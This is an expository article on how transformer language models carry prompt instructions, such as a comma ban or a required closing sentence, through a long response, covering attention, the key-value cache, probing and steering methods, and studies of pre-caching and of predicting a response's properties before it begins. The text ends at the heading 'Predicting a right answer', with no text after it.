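# How large language models carry instructions from a prompt through a long response

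## What happens to a prompt inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. English text averages roughly one token per word, while other languages often need more. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. To produce text, software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. The user's text is the prompt and the model's additions are the response, but the network processes both as one sequence, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

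Nothing in this procedure mentions instructions. Jurafsky and Martin explain instruction-following as a matter of probable continuations. Models train on a great deal of text in which answers follow questions, and then on hundreds of thousands of further questions and instructions with suitable answers, so that after a request the likeliest text is text that meets it. This accounts well enough for the first words of a response. It is less clear how it works for a requirement that falls due much later. Take this request:

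> Explain how vaccines work in exactly five bullet points, use no commas, and end with the sentence 'Ask your doctor.'

The prompt contains three constraints, or requirements that the response must meet. The ban on commas is a continuous constraint, which applies to every token. The five bullet points are a counted constraint, so the list must continue after the fourth and stop after the fifth. The closing sentence is a terminal constraint, which requires action only at the end. A response might run to 200 tokens, and "Ask your doctor." would be wrong at nearly all of them.

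### From tokens to a prediction

Almost all current language models are transformers, though some recent ones replace part of the standard architecture. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers it looks up in a learned table, and combines it with information about the token's position. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, usually from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, earlier draft). The numbers the network computes at a given layer and token position are called activations.

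Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream, and every token position has its own. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues worked out the details in toy models of at most two layers, but their description only restates the transformer's arithmetic, so it holds for models of any size.

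A layer has two main parts. The feedforward network works on one position at a time, with no access to the others. Attention is the operation by which one position reads information from earlier positions, and as Jurafsky and Martin point out, it is the only part of the layer that does so. From the residual stream at each position it computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the stream by three learned matrices. To update position $i$, it compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

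$$\text{score}(i,j) = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1. The layer then takes the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by one more matrix, and adds the result to the stream at $i$. Queries and keys thus determine where a position reads from, and values what it receives. A layer runs many of these attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. For example, at the start of a new bullet point, one head might put most of its weight on the word "five" in the request, while another attends only to the previous word.

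After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a second softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### Reading the prompt, then writing

The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to and including that position, a property that *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states formally. Without this restriction, the training task would be trivial because the network would have access to the word it was supposed to predict. The standard way to enforce it is to set the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero.

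In the vaccine request, therefore, the activations at the word "vaccines" are the same whether the user then asks for five bullet points or nine. The number can affect only the positions from "five" onwards, and the closing sentence can affect only the prompt's last few positions. The final prompt position is the first whose activations can depend on the whole request.

Later tokens cannot change what the network computed at a prompt position, so the software needs to compute it only once. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes how serving systems use this. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, and every attention layer stores each token's key and value in the key-value cache. In the second phase, decode, the model produces one token per step, and the only new input is the token it has just written.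 At each layer, the network computes a query, a key and a value for that token, compares the query with all the stored keys, and appends the new key and value to the cache. *PrefillShare* (2026) writes the decode step as a function that takes only the last token and the existing cache and returns the next token and the new cache entries.

The cache is large. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, it stores 163,840 numbers for each token, or 320 KiB at two bytes per number. The vaccine request is about 25 tokens long, so its entries would take up about 8 megabytes, compared with a little over 100 bytes for the text itself. Serving systems save some of this memory by letting requests with an identical opening share the stored entries for it, as Li and colleagues report. Sharing gives correct results only because no entry depends on the tokens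 after it.

The residual stream at a new position starts with very little information. Suppose the model has just written "cells" in the middle of the third bullet point of a response about vaccines. The new stream begins as the table entry for "cells", just as it would in a response about batteries. Anything it comes to contain about the context, such as the topic, the list format or a ban on commas, arrives through attention, layer by layer. Later positions can't read an earlier position's stream directly, only the keys and values it produced at each layer. At layer 20, they can read only what earlier positions had computed by the time they entered layer 20. The top layer's output reaches later positions only as the token the model wrote.

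A standard transformer therefore keeps a growing set of entries that don't change once made, rather than a single running memory vector, so a "current plan" would not have to be in any one place.

Many open models of 2026 depart from this design. Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron replace most of their attention layers with linear-attention layers (24 of 32 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5), according to Shin (2026) in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*. A linear-attention layer keeps one fixed-size block of numbers, the recurrent state, instead of a separate entry for each token. At every token, it shrinks the old contents by a learned factor and adds the new token's information. *PrefixChain* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 work this way too. These hybrids do have a running memory, in addition to the cache of their remaining attention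 layers.

Shin's measurements suggest that the two memories serve different purposes. Storing a memory at lower precision damages it slightly, and in the hybrids Shin tested, the models got worse at finding a given item in a long text only when the cache was damaged. Damaging the state hurt mathematical reasoning, lowering the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5's accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 60% to 34.5%. The roles are not fully separate, however, as *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear layers build the query that the attention layers use to search the cache. Research on how models carry instructions has mostly used standard transformers, so its results may need some adjustment for hybrids.

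### The three places where an instruction can have its effect

The prompt-conditioned state is everything the model has computed from the prompt that can affect later tokens. Halfway through the vaccine response, part of this state is in the cache entries at the prompt positions, which any later position can attend to directly. Another part may be in the activations at response positions. These include the residual stream at the current position and the cache entries from earlier response positions, which may hold information drawn from the prompt. The instruction also helped shape the text already written, which now affects what follows.

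The three constraints differ in how much of their effect the response text can carry. Someone who saw only the first four bullet points could not guess that the response must end with "Ask your doctor." If the model writes that sentence, the instruction must have reached that point through the cache at prompt positions or through activations at response positions. The number of bullet points so far also doesn't show how many there should be. But 150 words without a comma form a pattern that a model might well continue even without the prompt.

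A prompt's influence can persist in the generated text or only in the hidden activations, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Xiang (2026) points out in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* that if two prompts lead to different responses, a difference in activations halfway through may be a trace of the prompt or a reaction to the different text. The paper therefore uses teacher forcing, which gives both runs the same fixed continuation in place of the model's own output, so any remaining difference must come from the prompt. It also distinguishes a direct path, in which a position attends to the prompt itself, from relay, in which it attends to continuation tokens that already carry information from the prompt.

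The cache contains nothing that can't be recomputed from the model's weights and the text so far. The network computes the residual stream from the tokens and multiplies it by fixed matrices to get the keys and values. Random choices made in sampling affect the cache only through the tokens they produce. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which six models generated 30 tokens with the cache and again without it, recomputing everything from scratch. With the most probable token chosen at each step, the output was identical every time. The models were small, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and the runs were short, but size should make no difference because the result follows from the way transformers define keys and values.

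In one sense, the model starts afresh at every token and the cache only saves computation, because the model could rebuild the cache each time. But rebuilding it would mean repeating all the computation at the prompt positions, and the response depends on that computation. The newest position has only its own stack of layers to compute with, but at each layer it can use results already computed at other positions. For example, the position at "commas" may have combined that word with "no" and "use" into something like a ban. A position 100 tokens later can then use that result without having to work out the phrase. Whether models do some of this computation for the sake of later tokens is a separate question, which bears on how short-sighted next-token prediction is.

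### Four methods for looking inside

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts some property from activations. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 responses to prompts that ask for different numbers of bullet points and records the activations at the same layer and the same point in each. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The researcher fits the weights on 800 of the responses and then checks whether the sum predicts the requested number in the other 200. *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) treats a probe's accuracy as a lower bound on the information present in the activations, because a linear probe does little computation itself and misses information that a weighted sum can't extract. Probes can also succeed by memorising which words go with which answer. *Geometrically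 Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers guard against this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels. A probe that also learns the random labels is memorising words rather than detecting the concept.

The other methods interfere with the model. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as one that asks for five bullet points and one that asks for three. The researcher then copies an activation from the second run into the matching place in the first and lets the first run continue. If the list now stops after three bullet points, that activation affects the list's length.

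A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. To make the model avoid commas, for example, they commonly average the activations over many prompts that forbid commas and subtract the average over similar prompts that do not. They then add the difference to the residual stream while the model answers a prompt with no such ban. If the commas disappear, adding the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, but the model may still use some other means to obey a ban that a user has typed.

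Attention blocking prevents chosen positions from reading other chosen positions. For example, a researcher can block all response positions from reading the words "use no commas". If commas come back, the response needed direct access to those words. If they do not, the result supports only a weak conclusion, because information about the ban may already have passed to other prompt positions that the response can still read, or the model may be continuing the pattern of the comma-free text it has already written.

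### Why a successful probe does not show use

A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the property it detects, because the activations almost certainly contain that information anyway. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard transformer with random starting weights and ordinary training, the probability that two different prompts produce exactly the same activations at the last position is zero. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding a match, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations at all its positions in a single layer. So in principle the last position identifies everything about the prompt, down to each comma and capital letter, whether or not any later computation uses it. A successful linear probe shows that the information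 is also in a convenient form, which is a real finding.

The gap is clearest when the correct method is known in advance. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on strings of nested brackets in which every closing bracket must match the last one still open. A probe could recover the nesting depth (the number of brackets open at a given point) from the residual stream, yet removing the directions it had found hardly changed accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. Activation patching placed the decisive step in the second layer's attention, since correct activations inserted after that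 point restored performance fully, while those inserted before it had no effect.

The networks, then, look up the matching bracket, and depth seems to be largely a by-product. But it would be hasty to conclude that they don't use depth at all, because further interventions on queries and keys showed that the directions for depth and distance play some part in determining where the networks attend.

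These were toy networks on a task that one lookup solves. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the same gap in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. They took a probe that detects whether a statement is true, and split the model's activations into thousands of features. Some features had both a large weight in the probe and a strong influence on the model's true-or-false answer. Removing them flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only had a large weight in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements that weren't used to select the features, the contrast shrank to about 12% against 8.5%. The probe's weights therefore give some information about what the model uses, but they are a poor guide to it.

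The gap between how easily information can be read from a model's internal state and how much it affects the output seems to depend on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the directions that best encoded a relation between concepts also had a fair amount of control over word predictions. In the larger Qwen3 14B, the relation was often just as readable, but editing it had little effect on the predictions.

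Activations can also affect a model's answer even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision models that count objects, found that patching activations in the middle layers changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily, but patching had no effect. Patching shows that an activation matters, but not what information it carries. If patching one position makes the vaccine list stop after three bullet points, that position may hold the number, or it may hold only a signal that a later position uses to find the number in the prompt.

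## Does predicting one token at a time make a model short-sighted?

Many people think a language model can't plan past the next word because it writes one token at a time. The strongest version of their argument starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, which scores the model only on how well it predicts the next token of existing text. When the model writes, each step gives probabilities for only one token, the model can't take that token back, and no plan constrains the next step. On this view, even if a response about vaccines ends with "Ask your doctor.", nothing earlier in the response prepared for that sentence, which was just the most likely text at that point.

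Recent proposals to change how models train often start from the view that predicting one token at a time makes them short-sighted. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) criticizes the usual method for making a model commit to a token at every step, and has the network first predict several later tokens in hidden form. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) argues that models trained on next-token prediction struggle with long-range planning and creative writing, and proposes training models to predict summaries of the text to come. An older essay, *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, used the failures of GPT-4, now several generations old, to argue that language models cannot simulate the future.

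The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a related complaint in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026): "There's no search in a pure LLM." LeCun uses "planning" to mean starting from a desired result and searching for steps that lead to it. Some systems generate many candidate responses and use a second network to pick the best, but he doesn't count these as pure language models. His complaint is narrower than the claim that models are short-sighted, because a model that does no search might still choose words that suit what comes later.

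### Three claims in one

The argument conflates three claims: that each prediction uses only local information, that the training objective is local, and that the computation is local.

A model that predicts one token at a time can still use the whole prompt and everything written since, because attention gives each position access to them. Models depend heavily on this access. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares versions of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained with and without access to earlier positions. The cross-entropy loss was 3.28 with access and 5.33 without. This loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model without access therefore gave the right token about an eighth as much probability, on a geometric average.

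The claim about the objective holds for pretraining, but the models people use have been trained further. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) describes the difference. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes whole responses, a checker scores each outcome, and the update makes every token of a high-scoring response more likely. A short program could check all three constraints in the vaccine request. If it rewarded a response for ending correctly, the update would also make the tokens of the first bullet point more likely.

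Pretraining is also short-sighted in another sense. *How LLMs Are and Are Not Myopic*, a forum post, points out that the training text is already fixed, so a model can only match what the writer wrote and gains nothing by choosing a token that would make later text easier to predict. Reinforcement learning removes this limit, because the tokens the model picks become part of the text that earns the reward.

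The remaining claim is that the network's computation at each position serves only the prediction at that position. Testing this requires experiments, but even if it were true, a good prediction of the next token would have to take account of what might come later in the text.

### The best next-token prediction depends on the ending

Let $C$ be the event that the finished text meets some constraint. The probability that a given token comes next and that $C$ also happens can be written in two ways:

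$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) \times P(C \mid \text{text} + \text{next}) = P(C \mid \text{text}) \times p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, C)$$

Dividing both sides by $P(C \mid \text{text})$ gives

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, C) = p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) \times \frac{P(C \mid \text{text} + \text{next})}{P(C \mid \text{text})}$$

Given that the text will meet the constraint, each token's ordinary probability rises or falls according to how much that token changes the chance of meeting it.

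Suppose a text has reached "Her sister is", and the next word is "a" with probability 0.8 or "an" with probability 0.2. The noun that follows will be "accountant" with probability 0.01 after "a" (as in "a chartered accountant") and 0.5 after "an". The overall probability of "accountant" is therefore 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108. Let $C$ be the event that the noun is "accountant". Conditioning on $C$ multiplies the probability of "an" by 0.5 / 0.108, or about 4.6, which raises it from 0.2 to about 0.93, while the probability of "a" falls from 0.8 to about 0.07.

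Suppose the training data contains many requests for a sentence about a sister who is an accountant, each followed by such a sentence. If the writers otherwise write as usual, "an" comes next in 93% of these sentences. A model that ignored the request and kept giving "an" a 20% chance would have an average loss of 1.51 at that position, compared with 0.26 for a model that gave it 93%. Next-token training therefore penalises a model for ignoring a word that hasn't yet appeared in the response.

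In the same formula, the constraints in the vaccine request affect token choices differently. The ban on commas makes the ratio for a comma zero at every position. For the closing sentence, the ratio stays close to 1 almost everywhere, because hardly any word choice in the second bullet point makes it harder to end with "Ask your doctor." The ratio falls to zero for a token that would end the response without that sentence. For most of the response, then, a model that keeps track of the ending would produce similar text to one that doesn't.

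Writing one token at a time isn't a handicap in itself either. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. *Large Language Models* (2026) calls this identity the heart of next-token prediction. A model that draws each token from the correct distribution therefore produces whole texts with the right frequencies, as if it had drawn each text in one go.

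Always taking the most likely token, however, is short-sighted. Suppose in the example that no single noun has more than a 10% chance after "a". Then "a" followed by any particular noun has at most an 8% chance overall, while "an accountant" has 10%. Software that takes the most likely token at each step would still start with "a". The model's probabilities are correct, so the fault lies in the rule for picking tokens.

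None of this shows how a network computes the ratio, or whether it does so well. Computing it exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all continuations that meet the constraint. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 200 tokens to go, there are $10^{1000}$ possible continuations, and the network has only a fixed number of layers at each token. At best it has learned an approximation, which might be as crude as a tendency to write "an" after certain requests.

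Training may also fail to find a good approximation. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which next-token training failed on planning tasks with one hard step and many easy ones. During training the model is always given the correct earlier tokens, so it can get the easy steps right from local patterns and never learn the hard one.

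### How later tokens train earlier positions

A network could meet a requirement that applies much later in the text by doing all the work when it gets there, or by doing some of it earlier and storing the result. Next-token training can produce the second behaviour because the loss at one token affects the computation at others.

Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The network uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position. Write $\theta_i$ for the weights as used at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the loss on the prediction made at position $j$. Then, as Wu and colleagues set out, the gradient of the total loss is

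$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve each position's prediction of its own next token. The terms with $j > i$ change what the network computes at position $i$ to improve later predictions.

Suppose a training example contains the vaccine request and a response that stops after five bullet points, but the model gives a high probability to a sixth, so the loss at that point is large. The prediction used the keys and values at the word "five" in the prompt, so the gradient flows back through attention to those keys and values and to the weights that produced them. Training therefore makes the activations at "five" more useful for a decision about 150 tokens later, as well as for predicting the next token, "bullet".

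In the reinforcement learning that McGoldrick describes, the updates make the response's tokens more or less likely, but not the prompt's. Apart from the last prompt position, which predicts the first token of the response, every prompt position therefore learns only from its effect on later predictions.

The gradient explains how a network could learn to prepare for later tokens. How much it does so is a separate question, because computation that helps predict the current token may also happen to be useful at later positions.

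### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs?

Wu and colleagues called the two possibilities pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help with later predictions, even if it is irrelevant to the current one. Breadcrumbs are features that the model computes for the current prediction and that happen to help later ones. For example, if a model works out that a text is a recipe in order to predict its next word, that result will also be useful for predicting the next hundred words.

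To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they devised myopic training. A myopic model has the same architecture as an ordinary one, and each position can still attend to earlier ones. But during training, the gradient from the loss at one position does not flow back through the activations at earlier positions. The model can therefore still use breadcrumbs, but training does not reward pre-caching. They call the difference in loss between the ordinary and myopic models the myopia gap, and use it to measure how much pre-caching helps.

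They first built a task that calls for pre-caching. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a coin flip that comes up heads with probability $p$. On tails, the correct output is just $x_n$. On heads, it is a sum over the ten previous numbers:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

The value $\sin(10\,x_n)$ is needed only at the ten positions after position $n$. A two-layer transformer can compute each sine at the position where the number arrives and add up the ten results later. If it doesn't compute them in advance, it must read ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in a single layer.

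The ordinary model learned the efficient method. With $p$ at 0.3, its loss (scaled to allow for how often heads comes up) was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Even with $p$ at 0.01, the ordinary model's loss was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10. At that setting, each sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, so most of the sines the network computed were never used. Linear probes found $\sin(10\,x_n)$ at position $n$ after the first layer. This is better evidence than most probe results, because a linear probe could not have computed the sine from $x_n$ itself.

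The result was much weaker on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The myopic model's loss was 3.40, only 0.12 above the ordinary model's 3.28. A model that could not read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where it could use all its capacity to predict the next token, but it fell behind as the text grew.

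They also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's prediction of the next one. A second network predicted each token using the ordinary model's activations at all earlier positions. It never had to prepare anything for later tokens, yet its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. For a model of this size, breadcrumbs explain most of what earlier positions contribute.

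Larger models appeared to pre-cache more. Wu and colleagues took open Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and gave them further training, either ordinary or myopic. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the ordinary and myopic versions grew with model size. Both versions started from ordinary pretrained weights, so the myopic ones began with whatever pre-caching the models had already learned. *How LLMs Are and Are Not Myopic* reports the same trend from informal experiments that trained models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures.

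These experiments are now mainly of historical interest as a guide to how much large models pre-cache. The largest model was tiny compared with the strongest of late 2026. The training passages were 64 tokens long, so the loss on one token could not affect how the model learned to process tokens further back than that. The experiments therefore did not test cases such as a closing sentence 200 tokens after the instruction. They also covered only next-token training, without rewards for whole responses.

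### Later tests of pre-caching

Pre-caching mattered more in the tiny transformers that Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained on simple children's stories in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a gap six times as large as the one in GPT-2. This may be partly because their version of myopic training is stricter. It also stops later losses from training the matrices that turn earlier activations into keys and values, which Wu and colleagues allowed.

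Grammar did not depend on pre-caching, since probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about as well in the myopic models as in the ordinary ones. Of the properties tested, only how far into the original story a token came depended substantially on pre-caching. That property is closer than grammar to what a model needs for a long-range constraint.

Rofin and colleagues also identified a mechanism distinct from pre-caching and breadcrumbs, which they call circuit sharing. Because the network uses the same weights at every position, something it learns to compute for one position tends to appear at others where it has no immediate use. For example, a network that learned to track the number of the current bullet point because it helps at line breaks might also track it mid-sentence. They found that circuit sharing and pre-caching together explain why a model that predicts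 legal moves in the board game Othello represents squares that have no effect on the next move.

If a position both predicts the next token and stores information for later ones, the two jobs might interfere with each other. Monea and colleagues tested this by giving the network two steps per token, one to store information and one to predict. Later positions can always read what the first step stored, but they lose access to the second after 64 tokens. The two-step design lowered the loss at all five model sizes they trained, which ranged from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At the largest size, the loss fell from 2.458 to 2.390.

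Most of that improvement came from the extra computation. A control model with the same two steps, but whose second step did both jobs, reached 2.410, so separating the jobs accounts for about 0.02. The conflict between predicting and storing is therefore real but small, and it was much the same at every model size.

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on what it has learned to do. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained models on path-finding problems and estimated how much of the computation before the first output token affected later output tokens. Some of that computation did affect them, even in models with ordinary next-token training, and the paper suggests that these models use extra computation to find the last token of the path.

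The strongest recent evidence for breadcrumbs comes from Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Rofin and colleagues removed individual features from its activations and measured the ratio of the effect on later predictions to the effect on the next one. A high ratio suggests that a feature mainly helps predict later tokens. They then trained a linear layer to use the activations at a single position to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The features this layer relied on tended to have low ratios, so most of the information that revealed later tokens was there to predict the next one.

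Rofin and colleagues conclude that this kind of look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs, not implicit planning. That is a reasonable reading for the next few words, but a feature can be useful at later positions without pointing to any particular word. For instance, a stored ban on commas would provide little information about which words come next, so a linear layer trained to predict those words would probably make little use of it.

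## Can the response be read from activations before it begins?

At the last position of a prompt, the model has processed the whole request but written none of the response, so a probe applied to the activations there can't use the response's text to make predictions. Researchers have used such probes to predict a response's length, its final answer and whether it will follow an instruction. It is harder to tell what the probes have detected, because a person could also predict a good deal about the response just by reading the prompt.

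Early work looked only a few tokens ahead. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a single activation vector from GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and tried to recover the tokens that would follow the next one. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the vector should reveal "York" as well as "New". Their best method inserted the vector into another run of the model, after a short prefix optimised to bring the information out. It recovered the token after next about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline using only the frequencies of adjacent word pairs. They tested it only where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text.

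Probes can read individual words from activations only a short distance ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on the activations of three larger open models as the models continued 1,000 passages of general text. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only word frequency. Probes trained on so few passages could miss a weak signal, but the result gives little reason to expect the wording of the third bullet point to be readable at the end of the vaccine prompt. General properties of a response are easier to predict.

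### Six properties of a response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict six such properties from the activations at the end of the prompt. They call the first two properties in the table "structure attributes", the next two "content attributes" and the last two "behaviour attributes".

| Property | Task for the model | Source of prompts |
|---|---|---|
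| Length in tokens | Answer a general request | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | GSM8K, MATH |
| Which animal appears | Continue a story with one sentence that introduces an animal | TinyStories, ROCStories |
| Which option it chooses | Explain briefly, then answer a multiple-choice question | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
| Whether its answer is right | Analyse a hard multiple-choice question, then answer | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
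| Whether its verdict is true | Discuss a statement, then agree or disagree | CREAK, FEVER |

The main experiments used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2), each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The models always chose the most probable token, so each prompt had only one response. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, which can do somewhat more computation of their own than a linear probe. Dong and colleagues trained them on 60% of the prompts, used another 20% to choose the layer and the probe's size, and tested them on the remaining 20%.

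The predicted and actual lengths had a rank correlation of 0.85 for the instruction-trained Qwen2 and 0.57 for the base version. A correlation of 1 means the probe put the responses in exactly the right order, and 0 means no relation. The number of reasoning steps was about equally predictable in both, at 0.82 and 0.84. In the other four tasks, the probes beat random guessing, which is right about 25% of the time with four animals, 20% with five options and 50% with two outcomes.

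The probes also worked on a second set of prompts for the same task, though less well, so they had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. The correlation for length fell from 0.85 to 0.64 in the instruction-trained Qwen2 and from 0.57 to 0.30 in the base version. The correlation for reasoning steps fell to 0.66 in both models.

In a separate comparison of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes predicted structure and content attributes better from larger models than from smaller ones in the same family. The pattern did not hold between families. Dong and colleagues take the trend within families as evidence that planning improves with size, but larger models also usually have longer activation vectors, which give the probe more inputs.

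Dong and colleagues also tracked two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer, through the response by applying the probes fitted at the end of the prompt to later positions. Accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model first forms an overview, then works token by token, and finally settles the details. A simpler possible explanation for the drop is that a probe fitted at the end of a prompt may fail in the middle of a sentence because the same information takes a different form there, or because it remains in the cache at the prompt positions and is not yet needed at the current one. The recovery is less surprising, since by then the text itself contains clues.

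When Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their own answers, the instruction-trained models' estimates were much less accurate than the probe's, and the base models' estimates were almost unrelated to the true lengths.

Most of these tests cover much shorter distances than a closing sentence 200 tokens away. In the story task, the whole response is one sentence, and in the first multiple-choice task, the model answers after one short sentence of explanation. The model may also work out the answer to an easy question while processing the question. In that case, a probe that finds the answer at the end of the prompt has found a result the model already computed, not necessarily a plan for the explanation that precedes the answer.

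### Will the model obey?

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, tested instructions closer to the vaccine request. They used five types: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a keyword a given number of times, include placeholders, and end with a given sentence. They combined each type with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé, and used a program to check whether each response obeyed. They trained linear probes to predict whether the response would obey in four open models with up to 13 billion parameters.

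The score they report is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. At the end of the prompt, the probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on tasks outside the training data. But when Heo and colleagues trained the probes on four types of instruction and tested them on the fifth, the average scores fell to 0.50–0.56. For the closing sentence, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.55 in the early layers. Training on 25 types, with 20 tasks each, didn't help.

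The probes had therefore not found a general signal of whether a model will follow an instruction, and may partly have detected the type of instruction. Models follow some types more often than others, and one of the four models, Phi-3-mini, followed every instruction about keyword frequency. In a test that mixes the types, a probe that identified only the type could rank many prompts correctly. It would fail on a new type, as these probes did.

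Steering gives some evidence that the direction affects whether a response follows the instruction. Heo and colleagues added the direction to the activations in the last layer, and the share of responses that followed the instruction rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. In Mistral-7B, it rose from 58% to 64%. Adding random directions lowered the share in all four models. Because the direction was added at the last layer, it can only have changed the choice of words, not strengthened a stored instruction. They also fitted the direction on the test data, although a version with separate data gave similar, slightly weaker results.

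To find out what the direction represents, the researchers changed 20 prompts in three ways, by swapping the task for a more familiar one, making the instruction easier, or rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. The shift in activations caused by rewording aligned most closely with the direction. This suggests that whether the models obeyed depended more on a prompt's phrasing than on its difficulty, which would help explain why rephrasing a request sometimes makes a model comply. The test covered only instructions to avoid keywords, in two Llama-2 models.

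In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) put one instruction in the system prompt, where a developer sets rules for the model, and a contradictory one in the user's message. For example, one might ask for JSON, a data format, and the other for plain prose. They used 41 such pairs with many wordings, and tested each pair again with the two instructions swapped. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts.

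A linear probe at the last prompt position predicted which instruction would win with 97% accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes so that always predicting the usual winner would score 50%. Because some instructions win much more often than others, Balp-Straffon and colleagues mainly compare the probe with a classifier given only the pair of instructions, their wording styles and which one was in the system prompt. That classifier reached 80%, so the activations added 17 points. In two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, they added 20 and 16 points.

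Even 80% may be too low a baseline. The classifier had no information about the task, and it added up separate contributions from each feature, so it could not learn that a style helps one instruction and harms another. Some of the 17 points may come from combinations like this, which are visible in the prompt.

They also steered Llama on four of the conflicts. Adding the average of four probe directions, one per conflict, raised obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53% of coherent responses. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes at the same layer raised it only to 16%, even though that direction was the best predictor of which instruction would win.

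### Predicting a right answer

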